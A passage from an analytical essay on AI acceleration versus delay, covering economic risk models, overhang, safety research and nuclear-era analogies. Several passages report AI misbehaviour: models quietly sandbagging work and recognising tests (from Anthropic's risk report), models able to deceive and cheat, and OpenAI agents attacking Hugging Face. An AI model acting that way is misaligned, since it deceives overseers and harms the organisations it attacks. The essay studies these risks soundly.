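Barnett also rejects the use of *Astronomical Waste* against AI. He argues that an asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave the universe empty, whereas AI systems that killed humanity would still exist and might build a civilisation that spread through the galaxy. He calls the AI case a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people who died, but it would not necessarily destroy the value of the far future. The main question is then whether acceleration would save more of those people than it puts at risk. Barnett adds that an AI clever enough to kill everyone would also be clever enough to transform medicine, so anyone who takes the danger seriously should also take the benefits seriously.

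He accepts some delays. He says a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it made extinction ten percentage points less likely, but a ten-year delay that made it one point less likely would not, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. (At the present death rate, about 620 million would die.) He favours acceleration because he thinks the risk of extinction is very low and a delay would hardly lower it.

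The unpredictability argument works better for housing than for extinction. As Habryka points out, extinction is one of the few events whose distant consequences people can predict, because a country whose people are all dead will not recover. A defender of delay can argue that people must be alive to do anything with the next billion years without forecasting what they will do.

Replacement is harder to dismiss, because it would be arbitrary to give conscious machines no moral weight just because they are not human. But nobody knows whether the AI systems that replaced humanity would be conscious, or would value anything worth having. Barnett answers that the uncertainty is symmetric, since an AI civilisation could also turn out better than a human one. That is doubtful, because a system that kills eight billion people has shown that it gives little weight to other minds, which is a reason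 to expect it to treat later ones badly too. Humans who waited could also still decide to create an AI civilisation once they understood it better, but they would lose that choice in a takeover.

### How much risk extra wealth is worth

Barnett's argument relies on gains in prosperity as well as medicine. In his 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones asked how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer but could destroy it. In his main example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. The society can stop running the AI at any time and keep the income it has reached.

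Jones measures how good a year of life is by

*u* = *ū* + *c*^(1 − θ) ÷ (1 − θ),

where *c* is consumption, *ū* sets how much it is worth to be alive at all, and θ is the curvature, which determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is 1, the formula becomes *ū* + ln *c*, and every doubling of income is equally welcome. With a higher θ, each doubling adds less than the one before.

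In Jones's model, another year of AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of losing everything. The extra year is worth the risk as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their yearly consumption. Jones starts from a value of about six times, which is roughly right for the United States. This multiple rises as people get richer, so eventually they should stop using AI.

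| Curvature (θ) | Years of running the AI | Final income compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

The acceptable risk falls from one in three to about one in 23 when the curvature θ rises from 1 to 2, although economists consider both values reasonable. When θ is 2, a year of life with today's income is worth 6 on Jones's scale, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Even infinite wealth would therefore justify a one-off gamble only if the risk of extinction were below one in seven.

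Poorer people have more to gain. With the same curvature of 2, a society with a fifth of that income would run the AI for about 21 years and accept a 19% risk. Extinction would kill people in rich and poor countries alike, so no level of risk would suit both.

Bostrom notes that Jones's society tolerates a much greater total risk if AI also lowers mortality. Suppose AI leaves incomes unchanged but halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, so life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200. If people discount the future at 1% a year, the value of the rest of their lives is proportional to 1 ÷ (1% + 1%) before the change and 1 ÷ (1% + 0.5%) after it. That value grows by a third, so they should accept a one-off risk of up to 25%. Extra wealth soon adds little to the lives of people who are already comfortable, but extra years of life are the same kind of thing that extinction would take away.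 The case for taking large risks in rich countries therefore depends much more on medicine than on growth.

### When speed lowers the total risk

Jones's model is about how far to take a dangerous technology. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, study how fast to advance technology, counting every catastrophe it could cause or prevent. They distinguish two kinds of risk.

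State risk comes from spending time at a dangerous level of technology. A world that can build nuclear weapons but cannot reliably prevent their use runs this kind of risk every year. Suppose humanity faces a 0.2% yearly risk of extinction until it develops defences that remove the danger. If this takes 50 years, the yearly risks add up to 0.1, and the chance of survival is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. If faster progress cuts the time to 25 years, the sum is 0.05 and the chance of survival is about 95%. Faster progress might first bring more dangerous technologies, so the yearly risk could rise for a while, but humanity would also leave each dangerous stage sooner. Faster progress helps only if a safe enough stage lies ahead. If the yearly risk never falls far enough, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed, as it is if progress stops forever at a dangerous level.

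Transition risk comes from the step to a new technology, such as a laboratory experiment or the launch of an AI whose effects nobody knows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the yearly risk as

(speed of progress)^ζ × (danger of the step).

If ζ is 1, going twice as fast doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the sum of the yearly risks stays the same. Jones's model works this way. If ζ is 2, going twice as fast doubles the sum, perhaps because people run several experiments at once and can't learn from one before starting the next. If ζ is below 1, going faster lowers the sum.

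Policy can strengthen the case for speed. Richer people have less use for extra consumption and more to lose, so they should spend more of their income on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that this can make faster growth safer even when ζ is above 1. But the result assumes a government that always chooses the best policy. If safety measures improve only with time, regardless of technological progress, faster progress can be fatal. In one example, technology grows more dangerous over time while protective policy improves with the square of the number of years. Total risk is then finite if technology grows slowly, so humanity may survive, but infinite if it grows faster, which makes catastrophe certain.

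Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are mostly state risks, and a superintelligence that people controlled might end them sooner. Loss of control is mostly a transition risk. It probably has a ζ above 1, because faster development leaves researchers less time to study each system before building the next. So speed can reduce state risks while increasing transition risks. Companies in a close race are also far from the ideal government that makes growth safest in the model.

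*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk of launching AGI with the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. If the aim is for humanity to survive, it should keep waiting as long as another year raises its chance of surviving the launch by a larger proportion than that year's other dangers lower its overall chance of survival. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational. He also found that selfish people should accept larger risks than humanity as a whole, so better safety techniques might lead them to launch sooner.

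### How much safer a year's delay has to make AI

The same reasoning gives a break-even point for a one-year delay. Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that a successful launch would save everyone still alive from ageing, disease and other catastrophes. During a one-year wait, 0.75% of people would die. Suppose also that humanity faces a 0.1% yearly risk (an invented figure) of extinction from causes other than AI.

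If humanity launches now, a person alive today has a 90% chance of benefiting. If it waits, that person must first survive the year, so the chance is

0.9925 × 0.999 × (1 − the new chance of an AI catastrophe).

This equals 90% when the new chance of catastrophe is about 9.2%, so the delay has to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.8 percentage points. Someone who counts all future generations equally would care almost entirely about humanity's survival. The 0.75% then becomes negligible, and the delay has to lower the chance of catastrophe by only about 0.1 percentage points.

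| Danger of launching now | Cut needed if only people alive now count | Cut needed if only humanity's survival counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.85 points | 0.10 points |
| 10% | 0.77 points | 0.09 points |
| 50% | 0.43 points | 0.05 points |

To be worthwhile for people alive now, a year's delay has to remove most of the danger if the danger is 1%, about a thirteenth of it if it is 10%, and less than a hundredth if it is 50%. Barnett's case therefore depends heavily on his low estimate of the danger. His two examples fit this calculation, because a ten-year delay starting from a 10% danger would have to remove about eight percentage points.

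Suppose safety research reduces the danger by a tenth each year. If the danger is 10%, a year's delay cuts it by 1 percentage point, which is more than enough to make the delay worthwhile for people alive now. If the danger is 5%, the cut is too small. For someone who counts future generations, a delay is worthwhile even at about 1%. The case for building faster as a route to safety depends on whether researchers could use an extra year that well.

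The estimate of other extinction risks matters most to people who care about future generations. If that risk were 1% a year instead of 0.1%, they would need a year's delay to reduce a 10% danger from AI by about 0.9 percentage points, ten times as much as before. For someone who counts only people alive now, the required reduction would roughly double, to about 1.6 points. The calculation also favors haste by assuming that superintelligence would immediately end every other danger. If cures took five years to arrive after a launch, a year's delay would still mean about a year of additional deaths, only later. But if some people never received the cures, or if superintelligence did little to prevent wars, waiting would do less harm.

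### Whether narrower AI could bring the same benefits

Waiting also does less harm if people can get the benefits some other way. If ordinary medicine and less capable AI could prevent half the deaths and half the other extinction risks during the delay, the required cuts in the table would fall by about half.

Bostrom accepts that other medical advances would justify a longer pause. In one version of his model, AGI is already available, launching it carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, and the best pause is 1.3 years. If other medical advances had already lowered the death rate as far as superintelligence would, the best pause would be 6.3 years. One reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such advances are, even though they would change his conclusions so much. Bostrom thinks that AI short of superintelligence might speed up research on ageing, which he gives as another reason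 for any pause to come as late as possible.

Barnett doubts that specialised medical AI could do enough. He expects AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, to improve health much less than general-purpose agents that can do human jobs. Medical progress needs whole industries as well as discoveries. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, he argues, because the scanners also depended on things like large plants for liquefying helium. He thinks people cannot have the benefits of AI agents without the dangers, because both come from the agents' general ability.

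He is probably right that a narrow system would not cure ageing by itself. But hospitals and laboratories could keep using existing systems while frontier development slowed, and many of the medical benefits of those systems have yet to arrive because new drugs must go through years of clinical trials. The only deaths a delay would cause are those that a more powerful system would prevent and existing ones would not. Nobody has a good estimate of that number, and 62 million a year is close to the most it could be at today's death rate.

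## The argument that building faster makes AI safer

The calculations about delay assume that safety research advances while people wait. But some supporters of speed think that researchers learn little by waiting, or that waiting makes powerful AI more dangerous when it arrives. They conclude that even someone who cared only about preventing a catastrophe should want to build it soon.

### Overhang

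An overhang is a stock of chips and methods that developers could use to build more capable AI but haven't used yet. Suppose developers train a new model every year with four times the computing power of the last one, close to the growth rate that the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024. If they stop for two years while the supply of chips keeps growing at the same rate, the next model can use 16 times as much computing power as the last. Researchers won't have seen the model in between, which might have revealed a new danger while it was still mild. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that capabilities and behaviour "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its safety case.

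In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a statement Altman published in February 2023, OpenAI used this idea to argue that it would be better for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly. An early AGI would have fewer spare chips to draw on, so people would have more time to adapt to each new level of capability.

That argument works only if chips are scarce when AGI arrives, and AI companies have since worked hard to make them plentiful. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Anthropic has made deals for another $500 billion of computing power, according to a critic's list that Mowshowitz reproduces. A developer that automates AI research today can therefore run far more copies of its automated researcher than it could have in 2023, and progress from there could be much faster. The stock of chips will keep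 growing, which could still be an argument that AGI would be safer in 2027 than in 2029, but it is at least as good a reason to build fewer chips.

The best reply to the overhang argument is that a stock of chips is dangerous only if somebody uses it all at once. A rule that limited each training run to four times the computing power of the previous one would prevent a sudden jump after a pause. Investors would also buy fewer chips if they expected a long halt. Better methods are harder to limit, because researchers can keep inventing them cheaply during a pause and inspectors cannot count them.

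Pacing can create an overhang of its own. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) suggests that governments could limit the computing power that laboratories use for research but let them keep selling access to their models. The chips serving customers would then form a growing reserve, which a company could switch to research if the agreement collapsed. Parrack rightly counts the large American stock of chips as a strategic strength, but any limit on research would need a plan for lifting it gradually.

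### Studying alignment on frontier models

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two reasons why alignment research may depend on frontier models. Researchers need powerful systems to study, because results from weak ones may not carry over. They may also need powerful systems as assistants. If both are true, slowing AI development also slows the research meant to make AI safe.

Amodei accepts that the first reason held in 2023. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He writes that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks this has completely changed. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spend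 it on alignment.

An invented example shows how the same belief can support speed at one time and slowness at another. Suppose five more generations of models will appear before one that could cause a catastrophe. Researchers learn 1 unit of what they need to know from each month they spend studying the first generation, and that rate doubles with each later generation.

| Months spent on each generation | Total time | Units learned before the dangerous model |
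|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months | 186 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 15 months | 93 |
| 2, 2, 2, 12, 12 | 30 months | 302 |

Doubling the speed of development gets researchers to the most informative models sooner, but halves what they know when the dangerous one arrives. They do best by moving quickly through the early generations and spending most of their time on the last two. Bostrom similarly advises building AGI quickly and then pausing. Alignment research's need for frontier models is therefore a good argument for speed while models are too weak for researchers to learn much from them, and Amodei thinks that time has passed. But nobody knows in advance which generation will be the last safe one.

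In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR evaluators Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

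The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and they kept all their conclusions. But the finding fits a pattern, since METR's 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report also relied on a model's limited capabilities, and Anthropic has since raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post about the new report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

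Amodei's view and METR's finding together make a strong case against hurrying now. Today's models can deceive and cheat well enough to be worth studying, but they still seem too weak to cause a catastrophe. The risk is low mostly because of this weakness, so making models stronger removes the protection, whereas protection from alignment training might last as models improved.

The second reason is that AI can do alignment research itself, an idea that has attracted the companies for years. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align stronger systems. Google DeepMind also hopes that AI will improve human oversight or even make it unnecessary. Automated researchers might do years of safety research in months.

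But the same assistants can also speed up capabilities research. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, safety research won't catch up with capabilities research, and it may fall further behind because people cannot check results ten times faster. Safety research can catch up only if it gets a larger share of the AI labour than it had of the human labour. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to its "superalignment" team, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it reportedly broke that promise and disbanded the team in 2024.

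Trusting the assistants is also a problem. In its report, Anthropic considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which models quietly do worse work than they are capable of across many tasks. Anthropic thinks its precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe from this, but warns that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Researchers can learn more from stronger models, but may not be able to take their behaviour at face value. A developer that believes in automated alignment research could use its existing models for it before training stronger ones.

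### Giving defenders the strongest systems first

An AI that can break into computers can also find their weaknesses for people to fix. Defenders therefore want the strongest systems before attackers have them. In his June essay, Amodei treated Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, as evidence that frontier AI poses real cyber risks. He later listed delaying Mythos among the costly decisions the company had made for safety.

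Defenders are safer the longer they have a system before attackers get an equally good one. Suppose defenders need four months to find and fix the flaws a new model can exploit. If they get the model in January and attackers get an equally good one in April, the defenders are a month short. If both groups get their models three months earlier, the defenders are still a month short. Building faster helps defenders only if it brings forward the date they get a model by more than the date attackers do.

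Whether building faster makes AI safer depends on where attackers get their models. If a hostile state is building its own without help, a faster American laboratory gives defenders more time. If attackers steal the American model, train a copy on its answers or wait for the public release, acceleration helps them too. *America First*, an essay on American policy towards open models (those anyone can download), says that the best foreign developers are only months behind, and that pacing American capabilities would plausibly also slow open models from the rest of the world. A developer can extend defenders' lead without building faster by withholding each model from the public until defenders have finished using it.

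Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. In a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, which ended in August 2025, AI systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. Once a repair is written, a hospital or power company still has to install it. Biological defence is even slower, because people must test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine however quickly an AI designs it.

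Defence may depend more on how much AI a country can run than on having the newest model. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, enough to run several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker even if the two countries' models were equally good. The United States would keep that advantage even if research slowed.

The claim is a good warning against letting attackers get ahead, and a country that stopped all AI work while its enemies continued would make a serious mistake. But it assumes that defenders can keep control of their own systems. OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, and the company has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Faster development would have produced more capable agents under the same inadequate controls.

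### Saving up a lead to spend on caution

A developer that is far ahead can stop to test its system without falling behind. Some people therefore want to build quickly now so that they can slow down later, when the danger is greatest.

Under Amodei's rule, democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over Chinese projects, meaning the time a follower would need to reach the capability that the front-runner has now. The rule limits the total amount of time that the leader gives up, so how long a slowdown can last depends on how severe it is:

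duration = lead ÷ (1 − the leader's speed as a share of the follower's).

For a lead of four months, the results are as follows.

| Leader's speed compared with the follower's | How long the lead lasts |
|---|---|
| Stopped | 4 months |
| Half | 8 months |
| Three quarters | 16 months |
| Equal | Indefinitely |

A leader in AI development that halts completely quickly uses up its lead, but one that normally moves faster than its rival can slow to the rival's speed without losing any of that lead.

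Parrack's estimates from late October 2026 suggest that the United States may be in that position. He thinks its research lead is only a few months, but that China would need several years to match its computing power. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so Parrack guesses that the American laboratory is about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. On those figures, it could slow to 53% of its full speed without the Chinese laboratory gaining on it. The American laboratory would need only about 29% of its computing power to match the Chinese laboratory's pace, which would leave the rest for safety work, security and customers.

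Other estimates also find a much larger lead in chips than in models. In a policy paper from May 2026, Anthropic called the democracies' lead in computing power substantial and said their main task was not to squander it. The paper cites an analysis, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, that expected Huawei to have 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That gap is bigger than Parrack's nine to one, but it is between two chipmakers, not two countries. Chinese laboratories also use smuggled chips and rent American ones in foreign data centres.

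Theft could wipe out the research lead before anyone used it. Parrack calls that lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by copying models or research secrets. He sees this as a reason to slow down, because laboratories need time to improve their security. Copying lets a thief catch up with the leader but not overtake it, and an advantage in chips is much harder to steal. A slowdown would also slow the imitators, so the lead may last longer than the formula implies.

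Building a bigger lead first would have its own drawbacks. If a country races to gain three months and then spends three months on caution, it launches on the same date it would have otherwise. It gets three more months with the finished system, which is useful, but three fewer to study earlier systems. If its rival speeds up in response, the extra lead disappears and both finish sooner. Bauschard warns that China could also see a growing lead as a sign that it is running out of time to act, which adds to the danger of a preventive war.

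Commercial pressure may be a bigger obstacle than spies. Several competing companies share the American lead, and one that slows down alone can fall behind its American rivals long before China catches up. Mowshowitz recounts that in October the safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed decisions he found hard to reconcile with Anthropic's call for pacing. They included its computing deals, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business from before his call for pacing, and that the company's sacrifices for safety far outweighed the items on the list. He agreed that the company could have handled the comment better.

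The comment matters because, if safety really required being first, a company could never safely give up its lead by slowing down. The computing deals also discourage slowing down, since Anthropic will need a lot of revenue to pay for them and earns it by building better models. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed shows that a leading company that wants more caution will not necessarily slow down on its own. It doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere, because he had asked companies to slow down together.

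A slower pace may hold these companies back less than they fear. Parrack suggests that a steadier pace might bring as much progress as a sprint by avoiding setbacks like OpenAI's failed training runs, forced pauses and cancelled release.

### Racing towards clarity

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in *Racing Toward Clarity*, part of a 2025 RAND collection, that faster AI progress could reduce strategic uncertainty. Governments don't know whether superintelligence is possible or whether it could defeat a nuclear deterrent, and people often plan for the worst when they are uncertain. If AI advanced quickly and still gave nobody a decisive advantage, governments would have less reason to fear losing the race. If it proved as dangerous as the pessimists say, governments could base negotiations on evidence rather than forecasts.

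The events of 2026 give this argument some support. Amodei names the break-in at Hugging Face as one of the two things that persuaded him to call for pacing, after years of warnings about hypothetical systems had failed to persuade him.

But faster progress has also made AI harder to understand. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) warned that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. The same month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early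 warning threshold. If evaluators with access to private data can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a foreign government has little chance of doing so.

Competition also encourages secrecy. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Building a system quickly can show what AI is able to do, but not who is ahead or what a rival intends, and a race gives everyone more reason to hide both.

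In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a race between two hostile teams is more dangerous when each knows the other's capability. If a country discovers that superintelligence is decisive because its rival is about to finish one, it has learned this at a very dangerous time. Joint testing and inspections could answer some of the same questions earlier, without anyone building the most dangerous system.

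### Whether safety work makes the eventual failure worse

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne question the assumption, shared by supporters of speed and of caution, that safety work makes a catastrophe less likely or less severe. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent her eventual fall. Giving her the chalk would be wrong, because she would fall from a greater height.

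The argument about AI has four premises. The first is that a safety failure, meaning an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to happen. The second is that the more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result. The third is that safety work raises the expected power of AI at its first failure. The fourth is that people should not do what they expect to make things worse. The conclusion is that people should not do safety work.

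Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and consider three kinds of reply. The first is the optimist's claim that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect control is much harder than destruction. They add that using AI to strengthen the safeguards doesn't solve the problem, because even if AI's power to protect people usually matched its power to harm them, a brief imbalance could be disastrous. The second reply is that people can reduce the damage after a failure. Cappelen and colleagues think similar difficulties limit this reply, though they accept that ordinary measures such as antiviral drugs are worth having.

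The third reply concerns what happens after the first failure. If a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, saving the village makes the first successful attack bigger. Saving it is still obviously right if the other attacks will happen anyway. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but they doubt that AI is like this case, because a small disaster might make a later one less likely.

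A rough calculation shows how much the argument depends on whether an early failure would prevent a later one. Suppose that without safety work an early failure kills 10,000 people, and that a later failure would kill all eight billion. If the early failure were sure to prevent the later one, safety work would save lives only if it cut the chance of the later failure below one in 800,000. If the early failure had only a 30% chance of preventing the later one, safety work would save lives if it cut that chance below just over 70%. So the argument made by Cappelen and colleagues works only if a small disaster protects people better than safety research does.

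They reply that if safety work makes one climb worse, it makes every later climb worse too. This overlooks that a climber starts again from the ground after a fall, while AI developers keep their models, chips and methods after an accident and can continue from where they were. The Hugging Face incident killed nobody and so falls far short of a failure in this sense, but OpenAI released a new flagship model within four months of it. The incident also led to the involvement of outside evaluators and to calls for pacing, so people do learn from small failures, and they can do so without giving up safety work to cause them.

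The argument is more convincing against some safety measures than others. Training a model to hide the symptoms of a bad goal lets a company release the model and build a stronger one while the fault remains, so AI is more powerful when it first fails. A test that leads a company to stop has the opposite effect. Even if all four premises were true, they would not support building AI faster. Cappelen and colleagues themselves suggest that policies following from the argument could include bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware.

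## Earlier weapons decisions made on worst-case premises

Nobody can yet check most of the forecasts behind the arguments for and against building AI faster. But governments have made similar choices about earlier weapons, and in several cases archives, defectors or captured papers later showed what the other side had been doing. American leaders built the atomic bomb, expanded their missile force and invaded Iraq partly out of fear of what an enemy might have. They also gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, which secretly continued its own program.

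### The race against a German bomb

The chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission in Germany in December 1938, and by the end of April 1939 the German war office had a secret nuclear project. Several of the physicists who urged Britain and the United States to build a bomb were refugees from Hitler who knew how good their former colleagues were. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, quotes one of them, Otto Frisch, who said he did not keep quiet about the idea because it was fairly obvious and some German scientists had very probably had it too.

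The fear of a German bomb was reasonable. Germany at first had more political support for nuclear research than the United States, and it had the industry, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the Americans spent on the Manhattan Project. But the Nazis had driven out many of the best physicists, and those who stayed never asked for the resources a bomb would have needed. According to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Germany had mostly given up by 1942, when the American effort became serious. The United States spent about $15 million in the first three years of its programme and $1.8 billion in the next three.

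Late in 1944, investigators following the Allied armies across France found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the Allied project only to deter Hitler from using a bomb. He had stayed on unhappily for a while because, as he explains in the profile *Joseph Rotblat*, the Germans might have found a shortcut. When he heard that they had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

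Hardly anyone followed Rotblat in leaving the project. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that the colleagues who had shared his original motive most often said they stayed out of scientific curiosity, to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. The project's military head, General Leslie Groves, had already remarked over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Security officers also forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving, so his departure didn't start the debate among his colleagues that it should have. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first bomb was ready to test.

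Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* treats the Manhattan Project as a race that rested on a mistake. Albert Einstein came to a similar view, and said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail to build a bomb. Ord, however, considers racing a reasonable way to keep Hitler from being the only one with a bomb. He seems right about the decision to start. A government that saw even a modest chance of a Nazi monopoly on atomic weapons had good reason to pay for protection, even though the danger never came. The decision to carry on in 1945 needed a justification other than the original fear of a German bomb.

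The race also did harm that the people who started it did not intend. Signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme. Soviet spies took so much information from Los Alamos that, in Ord's judgement, its scientists did much to speed up Stalin's bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had proposed bringing the Soviets in as partners to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill blocked the idea. With hindsight, the partnership would have risked little, because the Soviets were getting the secrets anyway.

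### Whether the first bomb could burn the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller noticed that the unprecedented heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and spread the fire around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the discussions, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending humanity.

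The physicists checked this fear by comparing how fast fusing nitrogen would add energy to the hot air with how fast radiation would carry energy away. The fire could spread only if the gain was larger than the loss. Where they did not know a number, they chose the value that made the danger look greatest, for instance by assuming that fast nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided. The calculated loss was still larger than the gain at every temperature.

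It is less clear how certain this made them. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, said physicists knew before the first test that ignition was impossible. But Compton told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he had approved the test after calculating the odds, which different accounts give as three in a million or one in three million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance would have meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting anyone born later.

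Ord admires the scientists for checking but criticizes the conditions in which they did it. Secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing the calculation, and the people doing it wanted the bomb to work. He thinks the chance of a serious mistake should have been below 1%, and doubts that it was. In 1954 scientists from the same laboratory predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 5 megatons. It yielded three times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. Ord suggests that a separate team should have redone the ignition calculation and another should have argued against going ahead, both of which were possible even in wartime.

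If the calculations had shown that a nuclear explosion could ignite the air, acting on that result would also have been harder than Compton's remark suggests. A German test would have carried the same danger as an American one, so stopping the Manhattan Project would have removed only the American share of the risk. The Allies would have had to warn the Germans and hope they believed the warning.

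The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to make a comparable calculation before they build superintelligence. He and three students call the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control the "Compton constant", according to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), and Tegmark's own calculations gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The request is sensible, but the name overstates the similarity. The physicists of 1942 had a good theory of how hot gases lose energy, so they could get a real upper limit by making a pessimistic assumption about one number, whereas estimates of AI risk have no such limit.

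### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American officials expected the Soviets to deploy intercontinental missiles quickly. The officials feared that by about 1961 a surprise attack could destroy so many American bombers on the ground that the United States could not retaliate in strength. The figures below come mainly from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) and *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961).

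| Date of the estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |
| True number | 4 |

The true number comes from historians at the JFK Library forum *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. One of them, John Prados, noted that it never appeared in any American estimate.

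The CIA had no case officer in the Soviet Union, and its spy planes could photograph only part of the country, so analysts relied on the assumption that Soviet leaders wanted the ability to strike first. In fact, Nikita Khrushchev had decided to deploy only a few of his first, cumbersome missiles and wait for a better model. He boasted to hide his weakness, and a spy on the staff of the US Joint Chiefs gave him access to the American estimates.

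According to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), in 1960 the Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have 200 missiles by mid-1961, while the CIA expected 150 and the Army and Navy 50. The lowest estimate was the closest, but the journalist Fred Kaplan told the forum that people discounted it because the Army and Navy had interests of their own. The Air Force had the opposite interest, since a large Soviet force would justify buying more Air Force missiles and bombers. But Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force had misread the data in good faith.

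The analysts also reasoned that a lack of firm evidence for missile bases did not show that none existed. Whether that is right depends on how likely reconnaissance was to find them. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the Soviet Union has ten bases or none. If reconnaissance has a 5% chance of spotting each base, it will miss all ten about 60% of the time, so finding nothing only lowers the chance that they exist from 50% to 37%. If it has a 50% chance of spotting each, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.1%. By September 1961 the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half the likely areas, which helps explain why the estimates fell so suddenly. Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates the definitive proof to a satellite mission late that year. Until then, nobody could refute Air Force generals who argued for the worst case.

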